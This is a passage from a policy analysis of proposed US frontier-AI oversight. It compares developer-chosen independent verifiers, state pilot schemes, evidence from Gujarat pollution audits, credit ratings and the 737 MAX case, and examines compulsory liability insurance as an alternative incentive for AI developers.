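Under H.R. 9925, each very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO. The bill leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It is stricter about the auditors who check compliance with safety frameworks. A developer couldn't hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and couldn't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The bill doesn't extend these bans to IVOs, although their judgements matter more and are harder for outsiders to check. It also doesn't stop developers from replacing IVOs that criticise them.

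The Under Secretary could copy the auditor rules and add limits on switching, but a future Under Secretary could weaken these requirements without asking Congress. The bill would require Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. These reports might reveal a problem, but only Congress or the Under Secretary could fix it.

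The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only if the IVO had caused it through wilful misconduct. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, with no justification and in disregard of an obvious and very serious risk, so even extreme carelessness wouldn't be enough.

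If an IVO knowingly approved a false report and the model then caused $3 billion in property damage but no injuries, the property's owners couldn't sue the IVO. They could still sue the developer, which gets no immunity under the bill. The IVO could lose its licence, and its staff could face prosecution for lying to the government, but the bill sets no penalty of its own for an IVO that lies.

Some protection from liability is reasonable. If an IVO earned $20 million a year from a developer and could owe $5 billion for a single mistake, one disaster would cost it 250 years of fees. Few competent organizations would enter the market, and those that did might be ones with little to lose. But a cap on damages would also have solved this problem, while leaving an IVO liable for some damages if it was careless. With near-total immunity, an IVO's incentive to be thorough depends heavily on the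 government's willingness to revoke its licence.

### The state schemes

The states have tried a different approach. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which AI companies opt in to verification and get greater legal clarity in return. Fathom is a nonprofit that has campaigned for IVOs and says it takes no money from AI developers.

| Scheme | Status | Mandatory or voluntary | Who licenses the verifiers | What the developer gains |
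|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Before Congress | Mandatory for very large developers | Under Secretary of Commerce | No protection from lawsuits |
| California SB 813 | Failed | Voluntary | State attorney general, in the original version | A defence against claims for injury and property damage |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed both chambers in 2026 | Voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | A seal of approval and supporting evidence in private lawsuits |
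| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 | Governor signed in 2026 | Study only | Nobody | Nothing |

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was closest to Ball's plan. Its original version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could then have used the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury. This defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it was open to the same objection as Ball's safe harbour.

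Connecticut's scheme offers developers less legal protection than SB 813. According to Fathom, the state would set safety goals, IVOs would work out how to test for them, and companies that passed could use the result as evidence if they were sued. A jury could presumably still find that a verified company had been careless. Developers would therefore keep more of their incentive to be careful, but fewer might think verification was worth the trouble.

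The pilot could provide some of the first direct evidence on how an AI verification market works. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate it and recommend whether to make it permanent. Problems with everyday AI products, unlike frontier catastrophes, happen often enough for researchers to count. But careful companies are the most likely to volunteer, so a low rate of problems among verified products wouldn't prove that verification had made them safer. The pilot also won't show how IVOs behave when a few very rich customers must hire them.

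According to Fathom, the Virginia law only requires the state's Technology and Science Commission to study IVOs. The law doesn't license any verifiers or give developers any legal benefit. Fathom still counts Virginia as the first state to advance the IVO model through legislation.

H.R. 9925 would probably not override Connecticut's pilot, because the pilot is voluntary and the bill overrides only state rules that impose obligations on developers. Illinois's compulsory audits are more vulnerable. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but doesn't specify whether "new" includes existing laws. If it does, the state rules could lapse as soon as the bill became law, a year before developers had to publish a federal safety framework. Trahan's revision avoids that gap by letting stronger state laws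 stand.

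## Who chooses and pays the private checker

The FRONTIER Act, California's failed SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot would all typically let developers choose and pay the IVOs that judge them. An IVO that hopes to be rehired has a reason to go easy on the developer, and the developer can look for the IVO most likely to approve its models. Weil considers this verifier shopping a key flaw in the American proposals.

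Weil expects the competition that is supposed to improve private regulators to make them more lenient instead, because a strict IVO would lose customers to its rivals. Supporters of private certification often point to UL, an American organization that has tested electrical products since 1894 and is now paid by their manufacturers. Weil answers that the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. They want a safety mark they can trust, so manufacturers need UL to be strict. If an AI model attacks a company's computers, that company may never have bought anything from the developer, so customers put much less pressure on it to hire a strict verifier.

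Car emissions tests have the same structure, since the driver wants a pass and other people breathe most of the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 American testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

### Whether the threat of losing a licence is enough

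Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. How well this works depends on how much business the verifier has. Suppose an IVO has n customers who bring in equal profits, and one of them deserves a bad report. An honest report would lose that customer. A lenient report would keep the customer but put the licence at risk, and with it the profits from all n. If d is the chance that the government discovers the leniency, honesty pays when

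d × n ≥ 1

An IVO with five customers should therefore be honest if the chance of discovery is at least 20%. With two customers, the chance would have to be at least 50%. An IVO with only one customer would lose its whole business by being honest, so even a 90% chance of discovery wouldn't deter it from dishonesty. Since there are only about five leading frontier developers, each new IVO leaves the others with fewer customers to lose.

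Weil replies that a government would need the expertise it was trying to hire in order to spot leniency, and that having this expertise would remove much of the reason for using private verifiers. His argument is a little too strong, because checking a sample of the verifiers' work takes fewer experts than doing all of it.

Two other safeguards are reputation and rules on conflicts of interest. Weil accepts that verifiers have some reason to protect their reputations, but expects the pressure from developers to be stronger. Conflict rules usually cover shareholdings and fees, but don't stop a developer from switching verifiers the next year.

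### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to fix the problem comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures pollution three times a year and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

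But the plants chose and paid their auditors. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and the plants paid about 24,000 ($480) on average, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half the plants at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

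- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

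The colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants that were still under the old system. The auditors of these plants had reported that 93% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, low enough to comply without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

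Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement was not due to more honest firms.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the board's penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than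 half. Accurate audits changed a plant's behaviour mainly where the government was likely to act on them. This is a bad sign for the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't count a bad assessment as a violation.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They couldn't tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Paying auditors for accuracy may have helped, since the pollution they reported jumped when that pay began. Re-checking may have helped too, since auditors became more accurate at plants in the old system after a college had re-checked one of their readings there.

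Two years may be too short to reveal whether auditors would eventually collude with the people who check them. Gujarat's board was still convinced enough to extend random assignment and fixed fees to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so officials can't use the choice to favour a plant. The new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

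AI assessments would be harder to re-check than pollution readings, because two honest teams could reasonably disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, whereas they should measure roughly the same amount of dust with the same equipment. Re-checks could begin with the more repeatable parts of an assessment, such as how often a model answers a fixed set of dangerous questions. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a customer's business, as an IVO certainly would.

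### Credit ratings and the effect of competition

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging borrowers, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

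For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating market. Then a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how competition affected Moody's and S&P.

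In industries where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies it rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

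Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the rating agencies' concern for their reputations. Accurate ratings cost money now and bring in business later, so an agency that expects smaller future profits has less reason to pay for accuracy. Becker and Milbourn doubt that borrowers caused the effect by shopping for ratings, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds, whether or not the borrower pays.

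Other researchers have disputed the result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and S&P's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, another competitor, did so. It also reports that stronger regulatory pressure reduced any tendency to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which a second agency improved the quality of insurance companies' ratings. The evidence that competition makes checkers lenient is therefore mixed, but it gives little reason to expect that competition alone will make them rigorous.

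Mortgage-backed securities, which Becker and Milbourn did not study, are probably a closer comparison to frontier AI. Agencies could rate an ordinary company from its public accounts, but the issuer of a complex security could avoid a bad rating by withholding information. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies had also badly misjudged house prices, so the conflict of interest explains only part of the failure. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act could demand a developer's records, which would make it harder to withhold information, but only after the developer had hired it.

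IVOs would also depend more on each customer than rating agencies do. At S&P's published rates in 2008, a company would have paid at most about $425,000 for a rating on a $1 billion bond. Moody's had revenue of $2.26 billion in 2007, so an agency of that size could easily afford to lose one such customer. An IVO with four developers as customers would lose a quarter of its business if one left. Mistakes would take longer to damage an IVO's reputation than a rating agency's. Feedback on ratings is already slow, because many corporate bonds mature ten or twenty years after their first rating, but an IVO could approve dangerous models for decades without a catastrophe.

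### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to appoint the Boeing employees who certified the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. From 2009, Boeing selected them, and they reported to a Boeing office.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor data triggered it before both crashes, which killed 346 people. The transportation committee of the U.S. House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

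The committee also obtained a Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees with FAA duties who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

A 2019 review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA didn't understand MCAS well enough to assess it independently. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in development without sending the FAA any certification documents that described the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

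The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Congress chose a cheaper reform in 2020. It gave the FAA the power to approve the people manufacturers select for this work and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them, but Boeing still pays the salaries of those it selects.

An IVO's staff wouldn't work for the developer, so they wouldn't fear for their careers in the same way. But an IVO could easily miss a change like the one to MCAS, since a developer can retrain a model or loosen its safeguards in days. The FRONTIER Act's continuous monitoring requirement would help only if the developer had to tell the IVO about such changes before making them.

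### The White House Accord

Six AI companies have already promised to hire outside checkers. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

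The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditor has no deadline for finishing its work.

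The companies must therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check. Four weeks is also very little time to find an auditor, so some companies may choose a firm they already work with.

A company that misses these dates faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Some of the measures could become enforceable sooner in California, where a large developer that included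 the audit promise in its published safety framework would be legally required to keep it.

Very little is known about how independent the auditors will be. Desai (2026), whose company sells this kind of assessment, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then audit them. It could also agree to leave the most serious risks out of the audit, and customers might mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. She recommends that auditors disclose their commercial ties before starting, explain their methods and let someone independent review their work.

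Gujarat's old system had stricter rules than the accord, yet its auditors still reported false results on a large scale. AI companies get more public attention than Gujarat's textile mills did, and auditors with valuable reputations may resist pressure better. But the accord sends the auditors' reports to a committee of the company's board, so outsiders may never see the findings they would need to judge the auditors.

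### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The table ranks five remedies by the strength of the evidence for them. The order of the top three is uncertain because the Gujarat experiment tested them together.

| Remedy | Evidence | July text of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Re-checking a sample of the checker's work | Gujarat experiment, with some separate signs of an effect | The government may order re-checks but doesn't have to |
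| Assignment by a third party | Gujarat experiment | Absent; the developer chooses |
| Fixed fees from a common pool | Gujarat experiment; studies of who pays for ratings and factory audits | Absent; the developer pays |
| Rotation | Supported by a study of factory audits, but did not prevent false reports in Gujarat | Absent |
| Liability for false reports | Made rating agencies more cautious but apparently no more accurate | IVOs are immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes |

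Duflo and colleagues argue that the first three work best in combination. If plants still choose their auditors, re-checks do little to stop a lenient auditor from attracting customers. If nobody re-checks the work, a well-paid auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Fixed fees might even do harm if auditors aren't assigned, because checkers are especially likely to compete on leniency when they can't compete on price, as Bennett and colleagues argue.

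*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides some support for both rotation and changing who pays. It examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, and when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. But rotation doesn't prevent shopping for a lenient auditor if the audited company picks the replacement, as plants did under Gujarat's three-year limit. For frontier AI, rotation would also mean regularly replacing an IVO that had just learned how a developer's systems work.

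The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue credit rating agencies. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that the agencies then lowered their corporate bond ratings and gave more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative to investors. An IVO that feared lawsuits might similarly fill its reports with minor criticisms. Liability could still deter outright lying, which the July text does little to punish. Weil would go further and replace IVOs with insurers, who would have to pay for many of the harms they failed to prevent.

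Of the other bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act avoids verifier shopping because its evaluators would work for the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order regular re-checks without new legislation, but Congress would probably have to amend the bill to stop developers from choosing their IVO.

A version closer to Gujarat's system would have each very large developer pay a fee into a common fund. The Under Secretary would then assign each developer a qualified IVO for two or three years, and CAISI would repeat a random fifth of the tests. If five developers each paid $20 million a year for their assessments, and repeating a test cost as much as running it the first time, the repeat tests would add at most $20 million a year to the $100 million total.

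## How liability insurance turns risk into prices and conditions

To deal with its auditors' conflict of interest, Gujarat stopped letting factories choose and pay them. With liability insurance, a developer can still choose the insurer that checks it, but the insurer has to pay for some of the harm it fails to prevent.

### From a legal debt to a condition of cover

Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital group's computers, and a court orders the agent's developer to pay $300 million. If the developer has enough liability insurance, the insurer owes most of that money. The insurer therefore has a reason to prevent such accidents, both before it sells the policy and while the policy runs.

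The insurer can inspect the developer's security and refuse to sell cover if the risk looks too high. It can charge more if the developer gives its agents wide access to the internet. It usually makes the customer pay the first part of each loss, called the deductible, which might be $50 million here. It can also require precautions as a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). If the developer breaks a condition, the insurer may refuse to pay.

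If an insurer refuses to pay a claim and the developer can't pay either, the victims bear the loss. British motor insurance largely avoids this problem because the insurer usually has to pay the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the driver.

These prices and conditions depend on liability. Trout points out that harms spread thinly over many people or without a clear cause are hard to address through lawsuits, and an insurer has no financial reason to prevent a harm that nobody can sue over. Weak liability also shrinks the discount an insurer can offer for preventing harm. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the insurer would expect to pay half as many claims and could offer only half the discount.

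The law usually has to make liability insurance compulsory, because a developer that couldn't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one.

### The judgment-proof problem

A firm can't lose more than it owns. If it has assets A and faces a loss L with probability p, its expected payment is

p × min(L, A)

The expected harm to society is p × L, which is larger whenever L exceeds A. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets. Because the company could never pay more than that, it might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) applies the argument to AI, since no single developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

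A developer with $20 billion in assets might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $20 million because it can't pay more than its assets. A precaution that costs $30 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would reduce expected harm by $50 million a year but save the developer only $10 million, so the developer skips it.

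Now suppose the law requires $40 billion of cover, which pays out once the developer's own assets have run out. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims, the premium is $40 million a year. The precaution halves the premium, saving $20 million, and still cuts the developer's own expected losses by $10 million. The total saving of $30 million just covers the cost of the precaution, so with any less cover the developer would skip it.

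Some precautions, such as a way to shut down every copy of a model quickly, make a disaster smaller instead of less likely, and these are harder to encourage. If such a precaution cut the loss from $100 billion to $50 billion, an uninsured developer would save nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it.

| Effect of the precaution | Yearly saving to society | Saving to the developer, uninsured | Saving to the developer with $40 billion of cover |
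|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of disaster | $50 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Halves the size of the disaster | $50 million | Nothing | $10 million |

Kim and Koh find in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* that when precautions limit the size of the harm, the best policy could be to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity.

Cover has to be compulsory because the developer in this example would pay $100 million a year for full cover, but expects to pay only $20 million without insurance. The other $80 million would protect its victims. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average profit never buys insurance against losses larger than its assets. A more cautious firm buys it only if it has enough assets to be worth protecting.

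### What the insurer has to see

The developer breaks even on the precaution only if the insurer can tell that the developer has taken it. If the insurer can't tell, the premium stays at $40 million whatever the developer does, and the precaution saves it only the original $10 million.

Insurance can make the developer less careful. Suppose the $40 billion policy paid from the first dollar, before the developer's own assets. A $30 billion accident that would have bankrupted the developer without insurance would then cost it nothing directly. If the premium also doesn't depend on how careful the developer is, the developer has no financial reason to prevent the accident. Insurers use deductibles to reduce this moral hazard, and Weil would prefer cover that pays only after the developer's assets are gone for the same reason.

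*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory insurance with a rule that firms must own a minimum amount of assets. An asset rule keeps out firms with too little to lose, but it doesn't make the others more careful. Insurance is better when insurers can observe how careful firms are; otherwise the asset rule may be better, since it creates no moral hazard. The case for insuring frontier AI therefore depends heavily on whether insurers can judge a developer's safeguards.

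Even an insurer that can't judge a developer's precautions may discourage some dangerous projects. For example, suppose a developer earns $50 million a year from a risky model. Without insurance, it keeps the model running because it expects to pay only $20 million for damage that costs society $100 million on average. With compulsory cover, it also pays a $40 million premium, so the model is no longer profitable. Trout makes a similar argument for crude prices based on a developer's size and how widely it deploys its models. But under these prices, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

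The calculations so far assume strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts counted the $30 million precaution as reasonable care, taking it would remove all of the developer's expected liability instead of half. The developer would then break even on the precaution with only $30 billion at stake, so $10 billion of cover would be enough.

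Negligence liability works only if courts know which precautions are reasonable. It also lets insurers save money by helping customers avoid blame for accidents instead of preventing them. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes lawyers supplied by cyber insurers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, because the findings could be evidence of negligence. As a result, the company learns less from the attack. Trout recommends strict liability for AI catastrophes and rules that force companies to disclose incidents.

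Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the value of the extra safety.

### When an insurer can improve on the market

If a developer already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make it take less. Trout's framework therefore starts with the distortions that make firms careless, then covers what determines whether an insurer corrects them. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

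He had expected judgment-proofness to be the main distortion in frontier AI, but concluded that it isn't at the largest companies. He asked which companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thinks one company could insure commercially. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and could survive it easily, but several start-ups probably couldn't.

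A company with $400 billion in assets couldn't pay for a disaster that caused $1 trillion of damage. It would be partly judgment-proof, meaning that a court couldn't make it pay for all the harm it caused. Buying $20 billion of insurance would increase what it had at stake by only 5%, so commercial insurance can't do much about this problem in a company that large.

Trout puts more weight on other distortions. One is that rivals can copy safety research. Suppose a $60 million project would reduce expected losses by $20 million at each of five developers. None would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five could save $100 million in claims. Another is that developers share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and competitors could similarly bear much of the cost of an accident caused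 by a careless AI developer.

Trout also suspects that founders of AI start-ups are overconfident, and that the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer has less reason to share that optimism, since it has no stake in which of its customers wins the race. Regulators also make insurers plan for rare losses. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive the next year with 99.5% probability. These are plausible reasons to expect insurers to make better decisions, but Trout doesn't estimate how large any of these effects would be.

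Whether an insurer realises this potential depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market. A few large developers are easier to supervise than thousands of small businesses, and people in the industry told Trout that insurers give much more attention to policies above about $100 million. Insurers do worse when the technology changes quickly or claims arrive so late that the customer may no longer exist.

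Specialised insurers tend to understand their customers better. Trout particularly favours mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, because the owners benefit directly when losses fall. He also thinks an insurer with little competition will invest more in safety, since rivals can't take the customers it has made safer. Under a negligence rule, however, an insurer that covers the whole industry may resist safety research, because a new precaution could raise the standard of reasonable care and expose the insurer's other customers to lawsuits.

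### A shallow mandate and a deep one

Trout uses the framework to compare two ways of making insurance compulsory.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and the businesses that deploy their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
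| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude many dangers | Insurers may not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Permitted insurers | Almost any, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only insurers with strong finances, and no subsidiary that insures only its parent |

He expects the shallow mandate to achieve little. Insurers entering a new market often sell small policies and wait to see what claims come in, which gives them little reason to study the risk first. The largest developers would insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, and this would satisfy the law without involving anyone independent.

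A deep mandate would force the insurer to study rare disasters before they happened, but it would be difficult to find one willing to sell the cover. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year, but that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million.

Trout therefore wants governments to encourage frontier developers to form a mutual, which could borrow their engineers and would return any surplus to them. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies sell the cover together through a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares risks no insurer wants to take alone. Trout expects the association's premiums to be higher than the mutual's, which would give developers a reason to cooperate.

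Even the deep mandate would have little effect through prices. In the earlier example, $2 billion of cover would raise the amount at stake from $20 billion to $22 billion. The precaution would then save the developer $11 million instead of $10 million, still well below its $30 million cost. The insurer would therefore have to rely on conditions. If the law barred developers from operating without cover and only one insurer sold it, that insurer could demand the precaution. The developer would have to comply or stop operating, so the insurer would have much the same power as a licensing agency.

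It might not use that power, because the precaution would reduce its expected claims by only $1 million a year while costing its customers $30 million. In a mutual, those customers also elect the board. They would want to protect the industry's reputation from a reckless member, but they might also agree on conditions that were convenient for all of them. A mutual could therefore suffer the same kind of capture as a standards committee full of industry experts. Trout argues that it would still be independent enough because no single developer would control the board, but this gives less protection against an interest that all the developers share.

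Insurers and developers also share an interest in weaker liability laws and could lobby for them together. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby against this, and cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence.

### Weil's proposal to make insurers the verifiers

Weil would make insurance compulsory and replace the FRONTIER Act's IVOs with insurers. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. The insurer would assess the developer, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and write safety requirements into the policy. Developers would get no protection from lawsuits in return. Weil thinks Congress could do this by amending the bill.

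Weil's model is the early history of UL, the product tester. Fire insurers first backed UL because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment that could burn down buildings they had insured. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who lost money when it was wrong. An IVO has much less to lose from a mistake, particularly with the near-total immunity in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

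This incentive is strong for accidents that happen every few years, because an insurer that charges too little soon has to pay claims. It is much weaker for rare accidents, because a lenient insurer, like a lenient IVO, could go decades without a catastrophe exposing its mistakes. Trout notes that insurance staff may be tempted to sell underpriced policies and leave the losses to their successors.

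Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too. He says an insurer in such cases has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't capture.

He also claims that the government could supervise insurers without AI expertise of its own, since it would only have to set the amount of cover and apply ordinary financial rules. This seems too optimistic. To decide how much capital an insurer needs, a regulator has to know how much the insurer could lose in a bad year. If the insurer's only customers are frontier developers, the regulator can't work that out without estimating the risks of their models.

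Critics doubt that insurers can set sensible prices without a record of past losses. Trout cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue from the experience of cyber insurance that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any history of satellite losses. In his view, insurers need only a price they are willing to commit to, based on evidence such as a model's training compute, its test results and how widely people use it. They can charge extra where the evidence is thin, which he calls a tax on opacity, and a developer could reduce that charge by making its models easier to evaluate. Trout adds that an insurer can cheaply test an AI model by attacking it, which it can't do with a nuclear reactor.

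These are good reasons to think insurers would sell some cover, but they also have to charge careful developers less than careless ones. An annual premium of 8% of the policy limit would fund a full payout about once every 12 years. If insurers charged every developer that much because nobody could measure the risk, the premium would mostly be a tax on building frontier models. Weil's tax on opacity rewards safety only to the extent that better evidence shows which models are safer.

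AI also develops so quickly that a policy could be out of date within months. Weil proposes that each policy cover the developer for a year, including ordinary updates to its models. The insurer would have to reassess the risk and the price after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that anyone can run it. Workers' compensation insurers already adjust to change in a simple way, by charging an estimated premium and correcting it at the end of the year, when the employer's actual payroll is known.

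An insurer can check an employer's payroll much more easily than a model's abilities. It would depend on the developer to report changes to the model promptly, as the FAA depended on Boeing, and it might not recognise a dangerous new ability even with full access. But it has a stronger reason than an IVO to ask about changes, because it loses money if it fails to ask and an accident results, at least if the accident is small enough for it to afford the claim.

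Weil argues that preventing these smaller accidents would also make catastrophes less likely, because preventing either requires better containment, monitoring and protection against theft. The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach supports his argument, since a more dangerous model could have escaped through the same weaknesses. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, where the most important safeguard is a model's refusal to help. If refusals were failing, an insurer might receive few claims from hospitals or businesses to alert it.

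## Whether insurers have reduced harm, and what they cover in AI today

Insurers have covered dangerous technologies since the age of steam, but scholars disagree about what this long record shows. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argued that insurers can often regulate better than governments, because they see claims from many customers and lose money when they misjudge a danger. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, replied that this happens much less often than supporters of the idea believe, because insurers frequently lack the information or the financial incentive to make customers safer. For example, an insurer that pays for safety research can't easily stop its rivals from using the results.

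Both sides can cite real cases, but few include a measurement that separates the effect of the insurers' work from that of other changes at the time.

### Boilers, wiring and workplaces

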